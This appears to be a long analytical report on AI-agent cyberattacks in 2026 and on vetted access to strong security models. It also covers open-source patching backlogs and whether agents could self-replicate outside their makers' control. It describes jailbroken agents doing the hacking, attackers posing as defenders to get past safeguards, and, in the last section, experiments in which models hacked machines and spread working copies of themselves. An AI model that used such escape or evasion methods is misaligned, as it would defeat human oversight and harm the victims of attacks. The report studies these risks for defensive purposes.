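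In November a French-speaking hacker with little skill used an AI agent to steal an insurer's customer database and the archives of 13 town halls. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) reports that the hacker could not find the operation's output files. The agent, a version of Hermes that no longer refused harmful requests, wrote the programs for finding weaknesses, breaking in and copying data. It attacked more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland, and got into the insurer through a flaw that had been public since 2023. The security company SOCRadar reconstructed the operation from the hacker's server, which it found open to the internet.

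This is strong evidence that an agent can supply skill a criminal lacks. It is much weaker evidence of autonomy, because the hacker kept deciding what the agent should do next. The hacker typed 1,801 orders in nine days, which is about 200 a day, or up to 36 for each target.

In a case from Argentina, the attacker gave far less direction. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike told a conference that the attacker had named a healthcare organisation and asked a model to find a way in. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and used a common kind of website flaw. CrowdStrike had evidently seen the instructions, since Loui could describe what they contained and left out. Johnson reported that the company is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents.

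Two attacks in Taiwan reached more sensitive organisations. In one, a single person used agents to steal emergency dispatch records from Taipei. *BOSSAI*, by researchers at the security company Acronis, describes one operator with 12 agents and targets in 11 countries. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the attacker collected data from organisations in three countries. Headlines often give the number of targets, but many of the targets in this case may have lost nothing. Stealing dispatch records is a serious breach of privacy, but it doesn't necessarily delay ambulances.

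In the other case, agents reached Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, suppliers of government software and a government email system. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August but did not publicly blame a state. The account of the agents' role comes from Dream Security, an Israeli company whose chief strategy officer called their autonomy unprecedented in an attack on a government target. The ministry's confirmation does not establish that the agents were as independent as the company believes. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* adds that a person assembled the system from two open-source agent projects.

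In October an attacker broke into accounts at OpenCode, a platform for programming with AI. The company said 1.4% of its users were affected, and some reportedly lost as much as $1,700. OpenCode's founder, Dax Raad, said an AI had been attacking continuously for 48 hours. Ordinary attack programs can also run continuously, so AI involvement is only suspected on this evidence.

India's official incident response team, CERT-In, warned of AI-assisted attacks that triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). The attackers abused business procedures that the firms trusted. AI's role in the attacks counts as inferred because CERT-In's job is to investigate such incidents.

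| Case | Evidence of AI's part | What people did | What agents did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thailand's finance ministry** | Logged; leading role inferred | Chose the target, prepared tools, removed the need for approval | Explored machines and files | Several systems compromised; no sign of stolen data |
| **About 100 companies** | Probably logged | Started the agents and paid for them | Attacked more than 1,200 websites | About 100 breaches |
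| **Insurer and 13 town halls** | Logged | Typed 1,801 orders | Wrote and ran the attack programs | Customer database and municipal archives stolen |
| **Argentine healthcare organisation** | Logged | Named the target and asked for a way in | Found and used a flaw in 90 minutes | A break-in |
| **Taipei emergency dispatch** | At least inferred | One person directed 12 agents | Collected data | Dispatch records stolen |
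| **Taiwan's government and energy companies** | At least inferred | Assembled the system of agents | Spread to further organisations | Sensitive systems reached |
| **Indian financial and technology firms** | Inferred | Not established | Assisted the attacks | Unauthorised payments |
| **OpenCode** | Suspected | Not established | Attacked for 48 hours, according to the founder | Users lost up to $1,700 each |

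### What the official figures measure

Government statements about the reports they receive are the main evidence on whether such attacks are becoming more common, since individual cases can't show a trend.

On 24 November three NCSC officials wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The effects ranged from outages to compromised systems. The officials said Artex, an open-source tool meant for authorised security tests, was receiving the most attention, and they listed five other tools. Johnson reported that cheap open models or resold access to closed ones are enough for many attacks when used with such tools.

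The officials did not consider the attacks novel. They wrote that attackers were using known weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. This supports the view that AI mainly makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper. But organisations that have neglected good practice for years can't correct everything within weeks. The current tools are noisy, which helps defenders notice them, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

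The NCSC's statement seems to conflict with earlier reports. In late September, Alexander Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in software patches. In early November, he reported that experts still had not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws discovered. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated its "marked rise" to September.

The reports can all be right. Investigators often learn of an attack weeks after it happens, so a rise that began in September might not have been visible until November. The statements also refer to different things. If a country has 100 attacks every month and the number that use AI goes from 10 to 40, there is a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but no change in the total. Neither Johnson nor Martin gives a figure for the rise the NCSC described, so outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from additional attacks.

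According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate was about eight times as high as in the spring, or more. AI involvement is suspected in many of the breaches but not confirmed. A single break-in at a shared supplier could also produce reports from many of its customers, so 830 reports need not mean 830 separate attacks, but the rise is still large enough to need an explanation.

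The FBI's warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), is broader but gives no numbers. It describes "largely automated" campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. (The Trump administration has ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) The FBI draws on its own investigations and on victims' reports, so AI's part in these campaigns is at least inferred.

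ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that the bureau named no victims and gave no count of incidents, and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The FBI had already warned about Artex on 13 November, in an alert that dated its malicious use to at least August, so the bureau's December notice is partly an update on a known problem. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that CISA, another American agency, said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, on victims including federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations.

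Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said attackers had used AI in November against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Canada's government said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure. Alexander Martin wrote that Artex was also reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. Officials may have much better evidence in private, but until these governments publish their reasons for blaming AI, outsiders have to treat its role as suspected.

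Security companies report a similar rise. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, describes a Reuters survey of 16 firms, which found that breaches had risen by 30–100%. Some firms were so busy that they turned away victims. The firms blamed AI, but they earn more when companies fear attacks, and a survey of 16 can't represent the whole industry. Turning away victims is harder to explain as marketing, because it cost those firms money.

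### Does Lawson's criticism fit the record?

In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, published in October 2026, the communication scholar Sean Lawson argued that commentators blend suspected, proven and unrelated events. If he is right, readers may believe in a single wave of AI attacks that the evidence doesn't support.

Coverage of the FBI warning gives a good example for Lawson. Skinner wrote that the warning came weeks after widespread outages at Microsoft and several federal agencies. Skinner also reported that officials had attributed most of the outages to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture did have a security incident. Johnson wrote that some of the outages seemed to come from defenders installing many patches at once for flaws that AI had found. AI may have contributed to the outages in this way, but that would not make them attacks. A reader who remembers only that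 outages and an AI warning appeared in the same story could easily count the outages as evidence of misuse.

The Record's article on the Thailand incident ends with the attack on Hugging Face. Both incidents involved agents, but the Thailand incident was misuse and the Hugging Face incident was an unsanctioned attack, so they should be counted separately.

Published figures can also mislead. A doubling of breaches is the top of the range in the survey, but Kobie's article opens by stating that breaches have doubled. ThreatRoundup reports 8,427 exposed control panels for Artex, of which 7,596 first appeared after the tool's removal from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, so removing the original didn't stop the tool from spreading. Security researchers and authorised testers also use Artex, so the figure isn't a count of attackers.

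Claims that an attack was the first autonomous one also mean little unless they define what counts as autonomous. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident the first known autonomous AI cyberattack. Weeks later, a Tom's Hardware headline, citing an Israeli firm, described the attack on Taiwan's government in similar words. The second claim can be true only if the Hugging Face attack doesn't count, perhaps because its agents were working on a test and had no human attacker behind them.

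But Lawson's criticism doesn't apply to the whole record. Even if readers exclude every suspected or unrelated event, the theft from the insurer and the town halls is still well documented, and so is the agent inside Thailand's finance ministry. The August campaign against print-management software and the campaign that began on 25 September together had nearly 500 victims. Investigators knew what instructions the operator had given in the first and which models the hacker had paid for in the second, so they didn't have to infer the use of AI from the speed of the attacks.

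Lawson's criticism does not show that the suspected cases are false. The FBI may have withheld victims' names to protect them or its investigations, and Burnham may have had a classified report. A fair count of proven attacks would leave such cases out unless better evidence appears.

The Thai case suggests a check that Lawson's three categories don't cover. An event can be proven and relevant even if people exaggerate AI's part in it. Five logs of exploration prove that an agent took part, but not that it was in charge. Readers therefore need to know which steps the evidence covers, as well as whether AI was present.

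### Frequency, damage and autonomy

AI-assisted attacks very probably became more common in the autumn of 2026. The NCSC, Japan's regulator and the security firms all describe a rise, and they don't all share the same interests or sources. Nobody has published a reliable count of attacks by agents. The available figures can't be added together because the British statement covers attacks that used AI, while the Japanese reports and the survey of security firms cover breaches of all kinds.

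The known damage is mainly stolen data, compromised systems and fairly small thefts, which fits the first of the four outcomes, more ordinary breaches. The total could be much larger than these cases suggest, because companies rarely publish their losses and spies try to avoid discovery. But a very large disruption would be hard to hide, so the lack of a clear example is more informative than the lack of loss figures.

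The cases range in autonomy from the hacker who typed 1,801 orders to the one who had nothing to do after starting the agents. In every case with enough detail to tell, a person chose the targets or at least started the attack. Agents did more of the later work, including steps that some operators lacked the skill to do themselves. None of these records shows a criminal's agents operating for months while defenders tried to remove them.

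No publicly documented case of misuse clearly reached the second outcome, a major failure at a widely used supplier or in critical infrastructure. The attack on Taiwan reached seven energy companies, but access alone doesn't amount to a major failure such as a power cut. An attack on a service used by OpenCode's customers harmed a small share of them, but AI's part in it is unproved.

The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions may be the closest case to AI agents causing large-scale harm, because it took systems offline at a department whose payments millions of people depend on. Investigators would still need to show that the shutdown harmed large numbers of those people and that agents did much of the work. Burnham's statement that the attackers used AI doesn't establish either point.

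## Whether giving the strongest models only to vetted users buys defenders time

The attackers whose tools investigators could identify in 2026 mostly used open-weight models or versions of closed models that anyone can buy. AI companies want to keep stronger models from attackers for as long as possible. Vetted access is meant to let approved users find and repair flaws before attackers have equally strong tools.

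The argument depends on three conditions:

1. The models stay with approved users.
2. Rival and open-weight models stay behind.
3. Defenders use the interval to fix things.

By December 2026, there was little public evidence that outsiders had gained access to the restricted models, but open-weight models were catching up with those models within months. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unpatched.

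### How the programmes work

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation. It gave them and more than 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source programs. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. On 6 October it opened a wider scheme with three tiers, and Glasswing's members are moving into the top tier.

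OpenAI's equivalent began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of a product line called Daybreak. It has two tiers, Blue and Red.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: Defense Access** | Individuals and organisations with paid accounts | Identity, description of the work, basic account security | Studying malware, responding to intrusions, confirming flaws |
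| **Anthropic: Red Team Access** | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of security testing work, staff background checks, stricter account security | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits |
| **Anthropic: Specialized Access** | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
| **OpenAI: Daybreak Blue** | Individuals, companies and governments | Identity, intended use, risk | Studying malware, responding to intrusions, checking patches |
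| **OpenAI: Daybreak Red** | Organisations | The same, with separate approval for the newest specialised model | Advanced authorised tests, specialised hacking models |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days. According to its *Cyber Verification Program*, a company that wants Red Team Access must provide much more, such as professional accreditation or a record of flaws it has found. Applicants vouch for some of their own security measures, including background checks. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI also checks individuals' government ID and, since the autumn, has required them to log in with a physical security key or similar device, which makes a stolen password much less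 useful.

Approval relaxes only some safeguards. Classifiers often block work that both attackers and defenders do, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and approved users face fewer of these blocks. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data in every tier. OpenAI leaves the relaxed settings off until an administrator enables them, and it forbids customers from reselling their access or building it into products for others.

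To watch for misuse, Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in the programme and has people review alerts from its automated checks. The retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. Some organisations are exempt from data retention. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data on computers they control while automated monitoring continues.

The companies have changed what they withhold since April. The public could not use Mythos Preview at all. But Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the restricted model of that name is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest simulated network, to ordinary customers with standard safeguards, and relaxes them only for Red organisations. Keeping the strongest abilities from attackers therefore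 depends on the public versions' safeguards as well as on vetting. In Anthropic's own test of long hacking tasks, the publicly sold Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, higher than the restricted Mythos 5.1 at 61.7%.

### Have the models stayed with approved users?

The best-known leak happened on the day Glasswing began. Fortune (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord gained access to Mythos Preview, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. They used the model regularly, though not for hacking, for about two weeks before Bloomberg News revealed their access, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

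The leak did no known harm, but it shows that a company can vet its customers carefully and still lose control through a supplier. Because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, Anthropic could cut off the group's access, which it could not have done if the group had stolen the weights.

Anthropic's own records are fairly reassuring. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models. It was a case of illicit distillation, which matters because training on a stronger model's answers can help a rival catch up. However, the report covers only activity that Anthropic noticed and chose to describe, and it ends before the October expansion gave many more people access.

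Resold access is harder to judge. The NCSC's November warning, as Johnson reported it, mentioned attackers who used illicitly resold access to closed models, but no case of someone reselling a vetted account is publicly known. A vetted account would presumably be worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one, because the model would refuse fewer requests. Selling one would also be riskier, since the company knows who the customer is and may have kept the data.

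Attackers could also pose as defenders, as the group behind the 2025 campaign did with Claude for a time. Identity checks make this harder from an anonymous account, but they do less to stop a dishonest employee at a real security firm or an intruder who has broken into an honest firm's network. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

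The public record suggests a few leaks and no known disaster. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a spy with vetted access would avoid drawing attention to it.

### How long the lead lasts

When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it wrote that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no interest in using them safely. How long defenders keep their lead depends on which models attackers can use. These are mainly open-weight models and closed models whose safeguards attackers manage to avoid.

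Some experts doubted that, even in the spring, Anthropic's model was far ahead of other closed models. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview did beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at turning flaws into attacks, but not by a large margin, and OpenAI's later models have overtaken it.

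Open-weight models matter more, because nobody can screen the people who download them. In AISI's comparisons, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models on narrow tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November, roughly matched Mythos 5, from June, on three simulated networks, a lag of about five months. AISI's general estimate of the lag is four to eight months.

After Glasswing launched, defenders had about seven months before anyone could download a model that performed like the successor to Mythos Preview. The lead could have been somewhat shorter, because a weaker open-weight model may have matched Mythos Preview itself before November. It could also have been longer, because AISI's ranges test only some of the skills an attacker needs. In their paper for the National Academies, Bliss and colleagues had expected access controls to work only for a limited time.

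If Anthropic and OpenAI restrict each new set of abilities to vetted users, and open-weight developers stay five months behind, vetted defenders will always have tools about five months ahead of everyone else's. But each generation of models also finds flaws that the previous one missed, so defenders will have a new set to fix each time, within the same few months.

Attackers can succeed without tools as strong as the defenders'. The operator behind the August campaign against print-management software needed only a cheap open-weight model and newly published flaws, so withholding Mythos from that operator did not protect the victims. Vetted access delays attacks that need the newest abilities, such as finding zero-days in well-protected software, but most successful attacks don't need them.

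### Have defenders used the time?

A lead of five to seven months can be too short for defenders, because it has to cover getting access to the model, finding flaws, repairing them and getting users to install the patches. Suppose an open-weight model matches a restricted one after six months. A large software company waits a month for access, takes a month to find a flaw and two months to repair it, and its customers take another month to install the patch, which leaves a month to spare. A volunteer project that receives its first report in the fourth month and needs three months to write a patch will finish after the open-weight model is available, and its users will still have to install the patch.

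Microsoft, one of Glasswing's original partners, shows how many flaws a large company can repair. It repaired more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the company credits large language models for finding so many. Microsoft also repaired nearly 1,000 in September and 1,093 in November. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the year's total at more than 5,100, compared with an average of around 100 a month a year earlier. About two thirds of the year's repairs came in those three months.

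Microsoft has not said how many of these flaws Mythos found, so the figures don't measure what Glasswing achieved. They do show that a company with enough engineers can turn AI's discoveries into patches on a larger scale than anyone had before. When Microsoft released the patches, attackers were already using only one of the October flaws and one of the November flaws. Microsoft therefore seems to have patched nearly all of the flaws before attackers used them, although some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

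Open-source software has done much worse, at least on the public record. Anthropic reports some of its findings to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source projects, and lists them in a public ledger. The entries are coded so that outsiders can check them later without learning about unrepaired flaws. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Another 1,654 entries were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

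Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's count of findings rose by nearly 12,000, while the ledger showed only 15 more fixes. Garrity called the result "a staggering failure".

Anthropic's own dashboard gives a higher number of fixes. On the same date as the ledger entries that Garrity reviewed, it showed the following counts for open-source software:

| Stage | Findings on 2 November 2026 |
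|---|---|
| **Found by Claude models** | 37,966 |
| **Checked by outside security firms** | 6,376 |
| **Confirmed as real** | 6,009 |
| **Reported to maintainers** | 5,087 |
| **Acknowledged by maintainers** | 3,635 |
| **Patched** | 629 |

The ledger and the dashboard therefore put the share of reported flaws with a patch at about 4% and 12%, respectively. Garrity (2026) had already noticed this discrepancy in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity's list of public vulnerability records that credit Anthropic has 442 entries, which also suggests that the ledger's count of 217 is too low. Even by the highest of these counts, more than 4,400 reported findings have no known patch.

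Neither count covers the whole programme. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the dispute, points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair flaws in their own software without entering them in the ledger. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, but outsiders can't easily tell how many they have repaired. Garrity's review is therefore good evidence about open-source software but weak evidence about Glasswing as a whole. The work outsiders can't see may well have gone best, but Anthropic is asking people to take its partners' word for that.

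### Why finding outruns fixing

AI has made it much easier to search for software flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The steps after finding a flaw still depend on people, and most must happen in order.

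First, somebody must confirm that the flaw is real. Anthropic pays six outside firms to reproduce its models' findings and write reports on the real ones. By November, they had checked only about a sixth of the findings, and Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they checked. They count a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it, so the figure overstates how many useful repairs will follow.

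To go faster, Anthropic now sends some findings to maintainers without the outside check, which leaves the maintainers to do the checking. It had reported 3,225 this way, more than the 1,862 that went through review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 of them by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still needed a verdict. One project can't represent all 680, but curl's experience shows how much work a company can create for a volunteer by sending findings in bulk.

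Once a flaw is found, somebody has to write a patch that fixes it without breaking the program. AI can help with this, but less reliably than it helps find flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the relaxed safeguards that vetted users get, to patch six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely blocked every route to the flaw while leaving the program's behaviour unchanged. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. A maintainer who accepts such a patch may stop looking at a flaw that attackers can still exploit. Newer models may do better, and simpler flaws are presumably easier to patch.

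Finally, users have to install the patch. Companies often test each update first, and Krebs on Security reports that Microsoft's huge batches are straining the teams that do this testing. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra advised these teams to start with the 26 Microsoft flaws that CISA had listed by mid-October as exploited during the year. That is sensible when a team can't install everything at once, but a flaw is listed only after someone has exploited it.

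Releasing a patch can also put slow users in more danger for a while, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Faster discovery therefore helps organisations that update quickly much more than those that take months.

At the average rate since April of about 90 patches a month, maintainers would need roughly four years to deal with the remaining reports on Anthropic's dashboard. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many reports are only weeks old, some are mistaken, and maintainers will deal with the worst flaws first. But they would have to work several times faster to finish before the next open-weight model arrives.

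The experts quoted in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) also saw repair as the bottleneck. If they are right, the best way to make a head start more valuable is to pay for maintainers and testers. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, with patching as one of its aims. However, the fund provides credits for using Claude, so it does not directly pay for more of maintainers' time.

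### Who is left out

A company that restricts access to the best defensive tools decides who goes without them. In April, that choice looked arbitrary to some. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that a group of strangers on Discord had got hold of Mythos before CISA, the agency that helps protect America's civilian government networks, did.

The most common complaint is that small organisations have the weakest defences but are the least likely to get into a programme built around big technology companies. In response, Anthropic now accepts individuals and open-source maintainers for Defense Access. It also gives local governments in the United States $15 million in help, though StateScoop reports that this covers only publicly available models. And it is putting Mythos inside security products that return a finished result, such as a suggested patch, without letting the customer give the model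 instructions. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this carries much less risk than direct access.

That last idea is promising, but most small organisations have a different problem. A rural hospital doesn't write its own operating system and has little use for a model that finds flaws in one. It benefits when Microsoft finds and fixes those flaws, if somebody at the hospital installs the patch. Exclusion does more harm to small software and security firms, which could use the strongest models but may struggle to prove that they should have access.

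Foreign organisations face an additional obstacle. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police. These concerns are reasonable, since a government that can order a local company to share its account in effect has the model, but they can exclude an honest hospital supplier because of the country it works in. The US government also helps review every applicant for the top tier, so a foreign grid operator may need US goodwill to test its defences with the best tools.

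The US order of 12 June 2026 against foreigners' use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed how much depends on that goodwill. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, which frustrated the security firms that had begun to rely on them. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The order was meant to keep a dangerous tool from adversaries, but its immediate effect was to deprive approved defenders of it. Attackers could still use open-weight models, which the order did not affect.

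Anthropic can reply that it has since widened access abroad. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly joined Glasswing in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). That answers the charge that only Americans benefit, but foreign defenders still rely on access that another country's government can withdraw. They can reduce that risk by keeping a second model ready, even a weaker one.

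The strongest practical argument for open access is that a defender who has downloaded a model needs nobody's approval, can keep confidential records in-house, and will still have the model after a government order. Safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate work, as METR's investigators found when they used Sol to study the July attack. Hugging Face has an interest in open access because it hosts open-weight models.

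Open access gives attackers the strongest models on the same day as defenders. That would matter less if defenders could fix flaws as fast as anyone could find them, but figures for open-source software suggest they can't. Releasing the models to everybody might add more duplicate reports to maintainers' queues while giving attackers thousands of flaws to choose from. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI takes a middle position, arguing for broad access that "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

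A short delay before open release is easier to justify than permanent control by a few American companies. The delay helps most with software whose makers can produce patches within a few months and deliver them automatically, such as browsers and phone operating systems. Even a seven-month delay may do very little for a volunteer project with hundreds of unread bug reports or a hospital that updates its machines once a year.

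## Whether agents could spread and keep running without their makers

Vetted access protects defenders only while a company can cut people off from its model. It couldn't cut off an agent that ran from downloaded weights on hijacked machines and kept copying itself to new ones. What people should prepare for depends largely on whether agents can do this. A major failure at a widely used supplier or in critical infrastructure is a danger either way, but a lasting network of agents is possible only if they can.

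In tests, AI models have broken into machines and installed working copies of a model on them. Nobody has publicly shown agents doing this on real devices while defenders tried to remove them. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had not yet seen a self-replicating AI that was fully out of control, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's research.

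### What an agent would need

A self-sustaining agent would have to meet four conditions:

1. A copy of a model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but an agent that runs on a closed model would first have to steal the weights from its developer.
2. Machines to run it on. They need enough memory and speed, and the agent has to pay for them or use them without the owner's consent.
3. A way to spread. The agent has to reach another machine and start a working copy there, and that copy has to be able to do the same.
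4. Survival. New copies have to appear at least as fast as people remove old ones.

AISI used a similar division in RepliBench, a set of tests it published in 2025. Models at the time were fairly good at obtaining computing power from commercial providers but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. AISI concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

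AISI also warned that a model could pass every separate task and still fail at the whole process. If replication took eight steps, a model with a 90% chance of completing each one would complete all eight only 43% of the time. A modest improvement to 97% per step would raise its overall success rate to 78%.

### Models too large to escape

Matt Tait, a former GCHQ specialist, thinks the first two conditions rule out the most capable models. Johnson quotes him as saying there is "zero chance" that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves out and run in the wild. These models need "ultraspecialist" machines that are "functionally supercomputers", which exist almost only in data centres.

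Estimates of model size support Tait's view. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. At one byte per parameter, a model with 5 trillion would fill the memory of about 1,250 cheap TV boxes like those Anthropic later used in its experiments. Even if somebody connected that many boxes, the model would probably run too slowly to be useful.

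But a model doesn't have to leave data centres to escape control. Cotra's hidden group of agents would stay on the AI company's own computers. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's researchers also mention models that might break into other data centres or trick people into giving them credit for computing power. But the company's experiments did not show any model replicating through commercial data centres, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Data-centre operators have good reason to notice who is using their expensive chips, so they could probably find and remove copies sooner than the owner of a TV box would.

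A strong model can also spread a weaker one. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), by the research group Palisade, describes tests in which models broke into deliberately vulnerable machines and set up working agents there. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. A year earlier, the two companies' best models had managed 6% and 0%, according to a comment in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Opus and GPT-5.4 installed Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, rather than copies of themselves, so the new agents had only Qwen's skill. The result shows rapid progress in spreading but does not refute Tait's argument.

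### Who provides the computing power

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute argues that AI botnets have a weakness that ordinary ones lack. An ordinary botnet costs its operator little because it runs simple programs on other people's devices, but a swarm of agents also needs a model and enough computing power to run it. Lee told Sabin that a company selling access to a model can monitor the swarm and cut it off, while attackers who use an open-weight model have to pay for computing.

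The argument is strongest for agents that rely on somebody else's model. *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that sends requests to a model. They can spread by copying the text files, which is much easier than moving a model's weights. According to the essay, they could be as hard to eradicate as computer viruses and could evolve as they spread. But they depend on outside resources, so a provider that recognised the requests could disable many copies at once. Attackers could respond by switching to open-weight models, and Sabin reports that Anthropic has seen some do so after Claude's safeguards hindered them.

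Lee's second point, that users of open-weight models must pay for computing, doesn't hold if the agents steal it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) described a worm that ran open-weight models on the machines it had taken over. It spread across a test network of Windows, Linux and internet-connected devices, and worked out a separate attack for each target. Each new infection cost the attacker nothing extra, and no AI company could refuse the worm's requests.

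Stolen computing power is free but limited. Cheap household devices are plentiful and poorly defended, but they can run only small models, and slowly. Computers that can run strong models are rarer, and their owners are more likely to notice that someone else is using them. Ordinary office machines fall in between. A worm that needs a stronger model will therefore find it harder to stay hidden, though this limits it less than the leash Lee describes.

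### Anthropic's experiments

In September, Amodei warned of a persistent botnet but did not explain how one would get its computing power. A month later, Zhou and Freeman (2026) offered a partial answer on Anthropic's behalf in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

To test whether a small model could run on very cheap hardware, researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. The model ran, but it produced less than half a token per second, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. At that speed, writing 50,000 tokens would take more than 27 hours.

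In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman see this ability as an important difference from ordinary malware, which can't work out how to use a device its makers never planned for.

The researchers tested spreading on a separate network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. They put a worm on one computer and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Nolan reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to finish, and that it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With only five trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

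The smaller models could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, the models' success rate at setting up a new copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations. A worm might therefore become more capable as it spread, even if nobody released a better model.

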